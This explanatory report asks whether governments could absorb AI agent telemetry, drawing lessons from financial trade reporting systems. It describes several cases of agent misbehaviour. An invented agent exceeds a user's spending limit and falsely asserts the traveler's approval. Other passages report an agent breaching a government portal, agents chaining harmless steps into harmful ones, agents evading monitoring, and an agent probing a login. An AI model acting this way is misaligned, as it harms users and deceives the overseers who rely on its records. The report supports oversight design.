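# Can Governments Absorb and Analyze Large-Scale AI Behavioral Telemetry? Evidence from Financial Market Reporting

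## What AI behavioral telemetry is and why trade reporting is a useful comparison

AI behavioral telemetry is the machine-generated record of what AI systems do in use: the requests people send, the text and actions the systems produce, and the alerts raised by monitoring software. Companies that run AI systems already produce these records to fix faults and catch abuse, and some researchers and advocacy groups want governments to receive part of them. Whether a public agency could take in records on this scale and learn from them is a practical question that comes before most of the legal ones. Governments have almost no experience doing this with AI, but financial regulators have collected machine-generated records of trading for decades, and their successes and troubles are the closest thing to a test.

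### One booking and the records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that can act through outside software as well as write text. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from Boston to Lisbon on May 14 for under $700. The agent searches a booking site, finds nothing below $780, and buys the $780 ticket anyway, ticking a box to confirm that the traveler has approved the price.

The example is invented, but the records are typical. The first is the user's request, word for word. If the company keeps the reasoning text, which the model writes to itself before it acts, that comes next. The tool calls and their results follow. The agent calls the site's search function with the cities and the date, and gets back a list of fares. It then calls the payment function with the traveler's name, a card number and the ticked box, and gets back a confirmation number. The last record of the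 exchange is the agent's reply to the user. A separate program called a monitor may also read the run and add a score, such as 0.8 out of 1 for the likelihood that the agent overstepped its instructions.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a log format close to this. Both work at JFrog, a software vendor, and they note that the field has no widely adopted standard. Their session log is a timeline of events (prompt, chain of thought, tool call, result, reply), each with an identifier and a time. The log must name the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, but it doesn't have to name the model. That might suit a company checking its own code, but a regulator asking which model keeps overspending would want the model to be required and the harness optional.

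### Five levels of detail

A government could learn about the Lisbon booking in at least five ways, and finance has a rough counterpart for each.

| Level | What the authority would receive | Rough counterpart in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs | The whole timeline from request to reply, along with everyone else's | An audit trail of every order |
| Flagged events | The run, or part of it, because the monitor's score passed a threshold | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions |
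| Aggregate statistics | One booking in a monthly count, perhaps with the share that went over budget | Payment totals sent to a statistics office |
| Incident reports | A written account, if the failure counts as serious enough | Exchanges' notices of system outages |
| Records kept by the company and produced on request | Nothing, until an official asks for this run | Trading records that brokers hand over when a regulator asks |

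Records on request fit the list awkwardly because the company may hold a complete log. They differ in who stores the log and who decides what to look at. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the granularity of access (summary statistics, records stripped of identities, or identifiable records) from its quantity (every record, those that match an approved search, or named records for which the authority has given a compelling reason). The paper also points out that real-time monitoring needs no stored log. A program can raise a flag as the agent acts while the company keeps nothing else, so the evidence for a flag may no longer exist when someone reviews it.

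AI companies already report some flagged conversations to the state. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) describe a process in which software flags a conversation, staff review it, and the company decides whether to tell the police. A woman in Florida who had written to Anthropic's model Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office was arrested in September 2026 after the company contacted the authorities. In June 2025 OpenAI had suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but told no one. The following February, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six US companies and found none that disclosed the specific factual thresholds for a referral. An authority that relies on flags therefore depends on a filter it may not be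 able to inspect, and it learns nothing about the cases that fell below the threshold.

Aggregate statistics have the opposite limitation. They could show how many people let agents spend money for them and whether overspending rises after a new model comes out, but not why a particular agent ticked a particular box.

### Who holds the records, and who wants them

The deployer, the company that runs the agent and offers it to users, can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. As Chan and colleagues explain, the booking site sees only the part that concerns its own service. In the Lisbon case, the site has a record of the $780 payment and the ticked box but not of the $700 limit, so only the deployer's log shows that anything went wrong.

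Often others hold records too. A travel app may rent its model from another firm, in which case the app's developer receives the user's data and the model's host also processes it, frequently under an expectation of confidentiality. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) maps several such arrangements. It also notes that when people run downloadable models on their own hardware, no large company has the records. Even a large host may not keep records for long. Under one Google arrangement that Chan and colleagues describe, business customers could have their logs deleted after 72 hours.

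In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, an early paper on the subject, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI. Without their own capacity to measure it, they wrote, governments would fall further behind the companies and make hurried, ill-informed laws. They proposed that officials test products already on the market against existing datasets, which is much less than collecting a feed of company logs. A footnote excludes any access to corporate information beyond what an ordinary customer could get.

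By 2024, researchers were asking for data held inside the companies. Stein and colleagues argue that tests before release cannot fully predict what a system will do once people connect it to other tools and use it. They want governments to link information on where firms build models into products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. Most of the data they suggest collecting is aggregated, such as total volume of use, use by industry and region, and hours of downtime. One precedent they cite is the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, describe that flow as continuous. They are wary of going much further. They write that government scanning of consumers' chats would limit political freedom, and they mention arguments for monitoring usage only at businesses that run autonomous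 agents or work in high-risk industries.

Later proposals fall at different levels. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favors adverse event reporting, in which developers and users tell the government about failures after release. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) goes much further, but only for finance. It proposes that supervisors or accredited auditors collect anonymized, aggregated telemetry streams and event logs from many firms and search them for collusion or coordinated attacks that no single firm could detect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the EU AI Act relies largely on reports made before a product reaches the market, and calls for ongoing visibility into how agents behave. In *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls for "regular, sustained, and confidential federal visibility", but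 only into the automation of AI research at a handful of well-resourced developers.

Practice is well behind these proposals. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how companies still largely decide how, when and what to report, and do so one incident at a time. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. Some laws require companies to report the most serious incidents. In October 2026 a White House task force also called disclosure of security incidents mandatory, but its statement specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the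 end of the month, though *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that these pledges are voluntary. The task force's statement and the companies' pledges do not by themselves give the government any records.

A search of public sources in early December 2026 found no government that receives a monitoring feed, meaning a regular, mandated flow of AI records from a company. The search was short and did not cover China or industry-specific regulators, so such a feed may exist.

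### Orders, quotes, trades and the systems that report them

An order is an instruction to buy or sell, such as an instruction to buy 100 shares of a company at no more than $20 each. A quote is a standing offer by a dealer or an exchange member to buy or sell a stated amount at a stated price. A trade happens when a buyer and a seller agree on a price. Many orders and most quotes never become trades, because whoever placed them changes or withdraws them first, often within a fraction of a second.

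Regulators care about orders that are never filled as well as those that are. A trader can push a price up by placing large buy orders and cancelling them before they are filled, a form of manipulation called spoofing, and a list of completed trades would not reveal it. Reporting systems for stocks therefore count events, which are single reportable actions such as a broker receiving an order, passing it to an exchange, changing it, cancelling it or executing it.

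Other systems deal with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. A swap is a common kind, in which two parties agree to exchange payments, for instance a fixed interest rate against a floating one. Derivatives reports usually go to a trade repository, a company that collects them on behalf of regulators. Five regimes matter most for the comparison with AI:

- The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the US database of orders, quotes and trades in listed stocks and options, to which both exchanges and brokers report.
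- US swap reporting, which the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced, sends details of swaps to data repositories that regulators can search.
- The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) generally makes both parties to a derivative responsible for reporting it to a trade repository.
- The Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR) has European investment firms report their completed transactions to national regulators, chiefly so that those regulators can detect market abuse.
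- The Securities Financing Transactions Regulation (SFTR) covers loans of securities, and sales with a promise to buy back, again with reports from both sides.

Before the CAT, American regulators collected trading data at other levels of detail. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, recounts the history in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). For several decades brokers supplied trading records by answering questionnaires on blue paper, which is why people in the business still call them "blue sheets". An electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s and remains in use. Audit trails for particular markets followed, but combining them was slow and prone to error, and in 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build one trail across all the markets. The exchanges share supervision with the Financial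 Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' association. The exchanges and FINRA are self-regulatory organizations (SROs), which have a legal duty to police their own members.

### How far the comparison holds

Trading programs, like AI agents, act faster than people can watch. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC, or about 611 billion per trading day. AI activity is not obviously larger by number of events. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company whose 50 agents generate over 10,000 interactions an hour, or about 200 per agent. At that rate, it would take roughly 127 million agents running day and night to match the CAT's daily average. This comparison is crude because a page of model reasoning takes up far more space than an order for 100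 shares, but it suggests that the number of records need not be the first obstacle a government faces.

The arrangement of the parties is similar too. Many private firms, each with its own systems and reasons to do the minimum, send records to a public body that did not create them and has to make sense of them. The public body wants these records partly because some misconduct shows up only when they are combined. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that OpenAI found this with its own long-running agents, which had become good at stringing innocuous steps into something harmful, so the company had to monitor whole tasks rather than single actions. Spoofing investigators face a similar problem because they deal with orders that each look lawful.

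Finance is also politically relevant now because in July 2026 Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body for AI modeled on FINRA. The idea drew wide support, along with complaints that such bodies go easy on the firms that pay for them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) develops a version in which examiners would audit how developers train their models and monitor them after release. Neither plan includes an equivalent of the CAT, which a FINRA subsidiary runs. Anyone who models an AI body on FINRA will have to decide whether it should also run a similar data system.

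The comparison is weakest on what a record contains. An order has a stock symbol, a price, a quantity and a time, and a program can check that each field is present and plausible. AI records are mostly free text. If the user had written "ideally under $700", somebody would have to read the request and judge whether $780 was a breach. Language models can now do this in bulk, which is probably the best answer to this weakness, but some of their judgments will be wrong.

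Trades also have two parties, and where both must report, a mismatch between their reports exposes a mistake. An AI log usually comes from one company, with no second record to compare it with. In the Lisbon booking, though, the site has its own record of the $780 payment, which an authority could compare with the deployer's. This would be easier if agents attached identifiers to their requests, as Chan and colleagues suggest. But there is no second record of the user's request or the model's reasoning. So trade reporting is a better guide to handling records of what agents do to the outside world than records of what they read and write in the process.

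Reasoning text may also be unreliable. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an agent's own account of its conduct as the least trustworthy evidence, and reasoning text is close to such an account. Training may even encourage agents to find ways around monitoring, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). Traders also conceal things, but an exchange records the time of an order independently of the trader.

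What the authority hopes to learn also differs. A trading record can often settle what an investigator needs to know about a past event. People who oversee AI also want to predict what a system will do next, and a log is much weaker evidence for that. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that individual breaches offer little insight into whether the same service would act that way again.

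Most of these differences make AI telemetry harder to handle than trade reports. If agencies have had trouble with short records in fixed fields, they should expect more trouble with long ones in prose, so the financial evidence is more useful as a warning than as a reassurance. The comparison could still be too pessimistic. An AI feed need not resemble the CAT, since a government could ask for only monthly totals, and analysts now have software for reading text that the CAT's designers did not have in 2012.

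### The stages of absorption

Sending records to an agency is only one of the steps needed for the agency to learn from them. The first step is definition, which means deciding that exceeding a user's spending limit is a reportable event, and wording the rule so that two companies would classify the Lisbon booking the same way. Collection means getting the record from the deployer to the authority on time and in a readable format. Linking means matching it to the booking site's record of the same purchase and to the records of any other agents that took part. Correction means dealing with inaccurate, duplicate and missing reports.

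Storage comes next, which raises the questions of how long the authority may keep a traveler's name and card number and who might steal them. In analysis, people or programs search the stored records for patterns, such as a model ticking approval boxes more often than its predecessor did. The purpose of these stages is use, in which an official opens an inquiry, warns the public or changes a rule because of what the analysis found.

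Errors at one stage affect later stages but rarely earlier ones. If the definition leaves out the user's $700 limit, linking and analysis cannot restore it, and the analyst will see only an ordinary $780 ticket to Lisbon.

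## How trading records are collected and linked, and what AI records would need

### Reconstructing the flash crash

In the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, broad US stock indices fell about 5% in five minutes and rebounded soon afterwards. More than 300 stocks and exchange-traded funds fell more than 60%, and some shares that had traded at $30 or more moments earlier sold for a penny. The SEC wanted to know whether buyers had suddenly withdrawn from stocks, as many traders suspected, and whether this happened before or after buyers withdrew from stock index futures, which are contracts on the future level of an index. No agency or exchange had a record that covered all of this.

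To find out, SEC staff needed the order books of thousands of stocks. An order book is the list of unfilled orders at each price, and it changes from moment to moment. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release that ordered the system of that name, describes how staff first tried to build the books from the audit trails that FINRA and individual exchanges kept. They could piece together the trading in one stock over a given period, but they couldn't build the books for thousands of stocks because they couldn't put events from different trails in the right sequence or reliably remove duplicates. Duplicates arose because an order that a broker passes to an exchange can appear in both firms' trails under different numbers.

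Staff fell back on more than 5.3 billion order-book records from four exchanges, and testing even a small change to the method took a lot of computer time. The reconstruction took nearly five months and covered an estimated 90% of the day's trades and orders, which was enough to show that buy orders had dried up in the futures market first.

The futures half of the inquiry went faster. By early July the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures and most swaps, had a second-by-second analysis of the main index contract. It was studying one contract with one order book, so it had no records from rival exchanges to reconcile. But analyzing thousands of stocks takes more work than analyzing one contract, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the SEC's five months went on linking records. In 2012 the SEC said a consolidated audit trail would have made the analysis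 much quicker. The SEC was promoting its own rule, but the claim is plausible because duplicate records and trouble sequencing events had stopped its staff, and better identifiers and clocks can reduce both problems.

### The six-day timetable

The SEC first proposed that brokers and exchanges report in real time, but it dropped that requirement in the 2012 rule. Firms now have until the next morning. The timetable counts trading days from the day of the trade, so T+1 is the next trading day. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (March 2026) sets the current deadlines.

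| Deadline (Eastern time) | What happens | For an order placed on a Monday morning |
|---|---|---|
| T+1, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges send their reports | Tuesday |
| T+1, noon | The processor finishes its first checks and returns errors to the firms | Tuesday |
| T+2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data, without links | Wednesday |
| T+3, 8 a.m. | Firms send corrections | Thursday |
| T+6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see corrected and linked data | Tuesday of the next week |

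Before the amendment, regulators could see raw data at noon on T+1 and linked data on T+5. The processor, FINRA's subsidiary, estimated that the change would take three to six months. Regulators who can't wait until T+6 may ask the processor to link particular days sooner.

Reports that arrive after 8 a.m. on T+4 miss the main linking run. The processor must link them in a separate pass at least once a quarter, which can leave an order's history with more than one identifier. An analyst who returns to the same trading day months later may find links that weren't there before.

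Even the trading day had to be defined for the CAT, and the definition differs for brokers and exchanges. According to the SEC, a broker's day runs from 4:15 p.m. to 4:15 p.m., while an exchange's runs from midnight to midnight. If a broker sends an order to an exchange at 5 p.m. on Monday, the broker reports it under Tuesday and the exchange reports it under Monday.

Six days is faster than FINRA's older audit trail, whose data regulators could not use until T+8, but it is still too slow for one purpose the SEC had in mind in 2012. The SEC hoped faster data would let it freeze the accounts of fraudsters who make a quick profit and move the money abroad as soon as their trades settle, when cash and shares change hands. Settlement took about three days then. Most US stock trades have settled in one day since May 2024, so the money can now be gone before regulators see even the raw CAT data.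 Exchanges can still watch their own markets live, but the CAT is a tool for reconstructing events. An AI feed on the same timetable would help explain what an agent did last week, but would arrive too late to help anyone stop it.

### One order, two brokers and an exchange

The exchanges run the CAT under a joint agreement called the CAT NMS Plan. The plan's manual of worked examples for brokers, *CAT Industry Member Reporting Scenarios* (2025), includes one in which a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares of a company, XYZ, for no more than $10 each. The customer's broker passes the order to a second broker, which sends it to an exchange. The two brokers report four events.

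| Who reports | Event | Firm's own order ID | Handover ID | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker 1 | Accepts the customer's order | O23456 | None | 15:30:30.234456 |
| Broker 1 | Sends it to Broker 2 | O23456 | AO222 | 15:30:31.234556 |
| Broker 2 | Accepts it from Broker 1 | O34567 | AO222 | 15:30:31.323556 |
| Broker 2 | Sends it to the exchange | O34567 | XYZO555 | 15:30:31.324556 |

The exchange then reports that it accepted the order and, if it finds a seller, that it executed it.

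The reports have to be linked step by step because no single number appears in all of them. Broker 1's own number links the first two events, and the handover ID AO222 links Broker 1's sending of the order to Broker 2's acceptance. Broker 2's own number, O34567, links its two events, and XYZO555 links the second of those to the exchange's report. The processor follows this sequence, which the CAT NMS Plan calls a daisy chain, and gives every event in it the same new identifier. A regulator can search for that identifier to get the order's whole history.

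Matching reports also requires knowing which firms were involved. Each report of a handover identifies the sender and the receiver, and it includes a broker's registration number as well as its short code because two firms can have the same short code. The first report also contains a code for the customer's account, which lets regulators follow one customer across brokers without recording the customer's name in the trail.

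The SEC had originally wanted a simpler system, in which one identifier stayed with an order for its entire life. Many firms objected to the cost of changing their systems, and the SEC settled for requiring that the central database be able to link the events by some method. The daisy chain lets each broker keep its own numbering, and the central database links the records. But if Broker 2 failed to report, the exchange's record could not be linked to Broker 1's, and the customer's order would seem to vanish. With a single identifier, the two records could still be linked, provided that Broker 2 had passed the identifier on.

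Real orders are often messier than this one. A broker may split a large order into smaller "child" orders, or combine orders from many customers and trade them as a block. The CAT manual has grown to more than 820 pages to deal with such cases, and it went through 14 versions between February 2021 and January 2025. Some chains break inside a single firm because the broker's systems for taking and executing orders don't share order numbers. The SEC gave firms extra time to link those orders, and the deadline moved from July 2023 to July 2025 in three steps, according to the revision notes in the CAT NMS Plan manual.

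### Clocks and file formats

Regulators can use identifiers to put the events of one order in sequence, but to tell which of two unrelated orders came first, they have to compare times from different firms' clocks. The CAT's rules allow a broker's clock to differ from official US time by up to 50 milliseconds for electronic orders, and an exchange's clock by up to 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds).

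In electronic trading, a clock error of 50 milliseconds can make events appear in the wrong order. In the XYZ example, Broker 2 accepts the order 89 milliseconds after Broker 1 sends it. If Broker 1's clock ran 50 milliseconds fast and Broker 2's ran 50 milliseconds slow, the reports would show the acceptance 11 milliseconds before the sending. The handover ID would expose the mistake, because a broker can't accept an order before it is sent. Two orders from different customers share no such ID, so a regulator could not tell which trader had reacted to the other. Most AI agents take seconds over each step, so ordinary server clocks should usually be accurate enough for them, except when large groups of agents act in parallel and respond to one another.

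The SEC's original proposal required every firm to report in one uniform electronic format. The 2012 rule also dropped this requirement, and required only that the database give regulators uniform data. Brokers can submit files in JSON, in which each value has a label, or in CSV, in which the meaning of a value depends on its position in the row. Converting between the two formats is fairly easy, but reconciling differences in how firms describe the same thing is harder.

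Fourteen years later, the SEC is asking whether its 2012 decision was a mistake. The decision spared firms some expense at the start, but the processor has to use computing power every day to convert what it receives. SEC staff have also found that the variety of formats causes problems later, when they process and interpret the data. The agency has asked for comments on a common standard such as FIX, the message format many traders already use to send orders. Two industry associations told it in 2023 that taking reports directly from firms' FIX systems, instead of from records the firms create later, might have made it easier to match the two sides of a handover.

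### Swap reports without a common language

Early American swap reports were hard to use because the regulator, the CFTC, left the format open and had no intermediary to sort out the data. Dealers began reporting at the end of 2012. Less than three months later, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia told an audience of compliance lawyers that the data "is not usable in its current form" (O'Malia, 2013, *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*). Staff had told him that they could not find the "London Whale" in the files. This JPMorgan trader's enormous positions in credit derivatives had cost the bank about $6 billion in 2012, and the reports were meant to reveal such positions.

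O'Malia blamed the CFTC's rules, which told firms what to report but not which format to use, so each of more than 70 dealers used the format of its own internal systems. The rules called for over 1,000 fields per swap, many of which arrived empty. None of the agency's programs could load the files without crashing, even though the agency was receiving only thousands of swaps a day.

O'Malia (2014), a critic of the agency's haste, described much the same situation in *Disruptive Data* a year later, well after the first few months when a new system might be expected to have problems. Four repositories held the reports, each with its own search portal. Staff had to search each portal separately and scroll by hand through sometimes 200 or more columns for every swap. Two economists worked full time on the CFTC's weekly summary of the market. The repositories also applied different checks, so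 one might reject a report that another would accept.

The Treasury's Office of Financial Research agreed with him. Its *Swap Data Repository and Data Standards* (2014) called the data fragmented and inconsistent, even within the United States, and difficult to add up. The office added that comparisons between countries were harder still.

The remedy was to agree on identifiers and fields after reporting had begun. A legal entity identifier is a 20-character code for a company, so a bank is identified the same way in every report. A product identifier describes the type of swap, and a transaction identifier links all reports about the same swap. In August 2013 the CFTC's staff issued guidance on 30 fields for credit default swaps, with about 30 more to follow in each of three later phases. Even then, O'Malia noted that an industry association was proposing a transaction identifier that differed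 from the CFTC's. The CFTC rewrote its rules in 2020. Standardized fields became compulsory in December 2022, almost ten years after reporting began, and product identifiers became compulsory in January 2024.

The CAT links hundreds of billions of events a day, while the CFTC struggled with thousands. Format wasn't the only difference, since the two agencies had very different budgets and the CAT took until 2024 to become fully operational. Still, the contrast suggests that an AI feed would depend heavily on whether every company fills in the same fields in the same way. AI companies' logs follow no common format, much like swap dealers' records in 2012. Ordering companies to hand over their logs as they are would probably recreate the CFTC's problem with longer records.

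### What would count as one AI event

A CAT event has a clear boundary, but an AI agent's work is harder to divide into reportable events. A model produces its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and reporting each one would be far too detailed. Reporting only completed tasks would leave out the intermediate steps that an investigator might want to see.

A workable rule would be to record an event whenever something passes between two parties or has an effect outside the agent's own software. Events would include the user's request, a call to an outside tool, a handover to another company's agent, a request for approval and a payment. The model's private reasoning would not count as an event, but the company could keep that text under the same task number and produce it on request. The rule also avoids counting internal steps. Two agents doing the same job may take very different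 numbers of them, and the count would reflect the software's design more than its conduct.

| CAT event | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Broker accepts a new order | Deployer's agent accepts a task from a user |
| Broker sends the order on | Agent calls a tool or hands part of the task to another agent |
| Second firm accepts the order | Tool or second agent accepts the request |
| Customer changes the order | User changes the instructions or gives an approval |
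| Exchange executes the order | Agent has an outside effect, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file |
| Firm or customer cancels the order | User, monitor or agent stops the task |

Financial reporting is a poor guide to whether AI records should include refused actions. Exchanges used to report the orders they rejected, but the SEC ended that requirement in 2026 after the exchanges said they had never used the data for regulation. For AI agents, refusals may be among the most useful events to record. If an agent fails to get into a database, tries another password and then looks for a way around the login, a log of successful actions would show only the last step.

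It is also unclear who should report. In the CAT, both sides of a handover report it, which is how the processor notices when one of them is wrong. Some trading firms consider this wasteful where the exchange already has the information, and the SEC has asked whether one side would be enough. For AI, two-sided reporting would mean collecting records from AI companies as well as the airlines, shops and banks whose systems agents call. That would be a much larger scheme than any government is likely to want. It would be cheaper to have only deployers report and include a handover ID in each record. The authority could then ask the other party for its record when a case required it.

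### Identifiers for agents, and the logs that companies already keep

To follow a task from one company to another, an authority would need to know the agent, the company that deployed it, the session, and the model version. It would also need an equivalent of the CAT's handover IDs. Much of this exists already. OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard that companies use to record what their software does. In OpenTelemetry, a span is the record of one operation, and a trace is the set of spans for one job. Its conventions for generative AI, which its maintainers still classed as in development in 2025, add fields for agents and models.

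| What the authority needs | Nearest thing in OpenTelemetry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | A service name | Companies choose their own names, and nothing ties them to a legal entity |
| Agent | Agent ID and agent name | Two companies can use the same ID |
| Session | Conversation ID | It has no meaning at the next company |
| Model version | The model requested and the model that replied | A model name can stay the same while the model behind it changes |
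| Whole task | Trace ID | Any company along the way can start a new one |
| Handover | The ID of the calling span, which the receiver records as the parent | It works only if the caller sends the ID and the receiver keeps it |

The last two rows correspond to the two designs the SEC considered. A trace ID is a single identifier for the whole life of a task, like the one the SEC proposed and then dropped, while parent spans form a daisy chain. A 2020 web standard called Trace Context lets one company's software send both to another's in a short header on each request, so linking AI records across companies needs no new technology. However, companies use these tools mainly to find faults in their own systems, and they have little reason to pass identifiers to outsiders or to trust the ones they receive. The standard also allows a company to discard an incoming trace ID and start a new one,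 which is a sensible precaution against outsiders tampering with its logs.

Another gap in OpenTelemetry is that its generative AI conventions leave out the text of prompts and replies by default, partly because the text may be sensitive. This matters more for oversight than for debugging. A default log of the Lisbon booking from the previous section would show that an agent called a payment tool at a certain time, but not the user's $700 limit. A regulator could ask companies to extract such limits into a field of their own, like "maximum price", much as an order to buy shares has a field for its price. That would work for spending and for access to named files, but not for an instruction such as "don't upset my landlord".

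Proposals for agent identifiers try to fill a gap in logging standards. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and other researchers, builds on the earlier idea of labeling agents' requests. It proposes giving an ID to each *instance* of a system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the ID to look up information about it, including whom to contact if it malfunctions.

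The word "agent" can mean a product or a single running copy of it. A deployer can start a thousand copies of one agent with the same instructions, and any of them can start helpers of its own. A feed therefore needs an ID for the product, to show that a certain kind of agent often overspends, and an ID for each copy, to show which one made a given purchase. It also needs a record of which copy started which. OpenTelemetry can represent this branching, as the CAT does with child orders.

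None of these identifiers is proof of identity by itself, because an agent or the person running it could leave out its ID or copy another's. Digital signatures would make copying harder, but people who run downloadable models don't have to register. Brokers report under their own names because they would otherwise lose their licenses. Without a comparable penalty, agent IDs would mainly identify companies that were already willing to be identified.

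### A booking that crosses three companies

Suppose the traveler to Lisbon uses a travel company's assistant, and this time the assistant asks a booking company's agent to buy the ticket. That agent asks a payment company's agent to charge the card. All three companies report to an authority that uses the CAT's method.

| Who reports | Event | Company's own task ID | Handover ID | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
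| Travel company | Accepts the user's request | T41 | None | Under $700 |
| Travel company | Asks the booking agent for a ticket | T41 | H7 | Under $700 |
| Booking company | Accepts the request | B902 | H7 | Under $700 |
| Booking company | Asks the payment agent to charge the card | B902 | H8 | $780, traveler has approved |
| Payment company | Accepts the request and charges the card | P15 | H8 | $780, traveler has approved |

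With all five records, an analyst can find the fault within a minute. The booking agent accepted a limit of $700 and then told the payment agent that the traveler had approved $780. The travel company passed the instruction on correctly, and the payment company had no reason to object.

Now suppose the booking company is a small firm that runs a downloadable model on its own servers and doesn't report. The third and fourth records would be missing. H7 and H8 would each appear on only one side of a handover, so they would no longer link the request to the payment. The analyst could try to match the two by date and route, but if the booking company sold 40 tickets to Lisbon that afternoon, several payments would fit. The traveler's name would identify the right payment but would put personal data into the feed. A trace ID would also identify it, as long as the booking company had passed the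 ID along. The analyst would then see a request for under $700 and a charge of $780 in the same task, and the payment record would show who had vouched for the approval.

The CAT's coverage has similar limits. Its manual has separate instructions for orders that brokers send to foreign firms, many of which don't report to the CAT. But most US stock orders stay among firms that must report, whereas an AI agent can send requests to any website in the world.

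A break in the chain of records does the most damage when it occurs at the same handoff as the mistake. Suppose all three companies report, but the booking company's software discards H7 and starts a new trace. If the booking agent ignored the limit, its own records still show both the $700 limit and the $780 price, although the analyst can't tell which user was affected. If the travel assistant left the limit out when it passed on the request, the booking and payment records show an ordinary sale, and the only evidence of a problem is in a travel company record that can't be linked to them. An authority that looked only at complete chains would miss the mistake.

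People can also break the link between records. A traveler might copy the assistant's suggested itinerary and ask another company's chatbot to book it, but the copied text would carry no identifier. Finance has never solved this problem either. The SEC has excused exchanges and brokers until July 2030 from reporting the orders and quotes that people call out on trading floors.

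## Errors and missing records in reported data

An analyst can often see that a record is missing from a chain, but a wrong price or customer code looks just like a correct one. Regulators try to measure both missing records and errors, but their figures are easy to misread because an error rate covers only the records that arrived.

### Four measures of data quality

Suppose Bank A and Bank B make 1,000 trades with each other in a month, and both must report every trade. Bank A reports 900 and Bank B reports 950. Their omissions are unrelated, so 855 trades appear in both banks' reports, 140 in only one bank's, and 5 in neither. Of Bank A's 900 reports, 18 arrive late and 9 contain errors that the database's checks catch.

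| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Errors found ÷ records processed | Bank A: 9 ÷ 900 = 1% |
| Timeliness | Reports received by the deadline ÷ reports received | Bank A: 882 ÷ 900 = 98% |
| Completeness | Reportable events reported ÷ all reportable events | Bank A: 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| Pairing rate | Trades with both reports found and joined ÷ trades with at least one report | Both banks: 855 ÷ 995 = 86% |

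Bank A does well on errors and timeliness even though it failed to report a tenth of its trades. The regulator can't calculate completeness directly because it doesn't know that there were 1,000 trades, but it can estimate completeness using a second reporter. It takes the 950 trades that Bank B reported and counts how many Bank A also reported. Bank A reported 855 of them, or 90%, which matches its true completeness.

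This check works because Bank A did not control which trades Bank B reported. It fails when both banks leave out the same trades, perhaps because they misread the same rule. If Bank A had also omitted all 50 trades that Bank B missed, every trade in Bank A's reports would appear in Bank B's, and the regulator would wrongly conclude that Bank B had reported everything.

### When two reports disagree

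A trade repository can pair two reports only if both parties use the same transaction identifier. Finberg (2025) explains that matching is a stricter test because the other fields have to agree as well. Two reports of the same swap can therefore pair but fail to match.

| Field | Bank A's report | Bank B's report | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | SW7781 | SW7781 | Yes |
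| Amount on which the banks calculate interest | €50,000,000 | €5,000,000 | No |
| Fixed interest rate | 2.5% | 2.5% | Yes |
| End date | June 30, 2031 | June 30, 2031 | Yes |
| Current value to the bank | +€412,000 | −€405,000 | Nearly |

One bank's gain on a swap is the other's loss, so the two values should have opposite signs. A gap of €7,000 is normal because banks value swaps with their own models. The amounts, however, differ because Bank B mistakenly dropped a zero. The regulator can see that one bank is wrong but not which, so it has to ask both.

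If Bank B had mistyped the identifier as well, the reports would not pair. A regulator adding up the market would then count two swaps worth a total of €55 million instead of one worth €50 million. If both banks had copied the same wrong amount from a shared document, the reports would match despite the error.

Real mismatches often have equally mundane causes. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, compares the two sides of share transactions that firms report under MiFIR. ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) describes firms whose software strips the leading zeros from a trade's identifier, so that it no longer matches the other side's. In some pairs of reports, the trade times differ by about an hour. ESMA blames badly synchronized clocks, though an hour's difference looks more like a time-zone or daylight-saving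 mistake.

### The European record

EMIR reporting began in 2014, and ten years later a large share of reports still had not been paired with the other counterparty's report. ESMA publishes the share of records with each type of data problem.

| Problem | Earlier level | Level in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EMIR: no partner report | About 30% (mid-2024) | 10–12% |
| EMIR: missing valuation | Over 25% (spring 2025) | About 10% |
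| EMIR: outdated valuation | 25% (mid-2024) | Below 5% |
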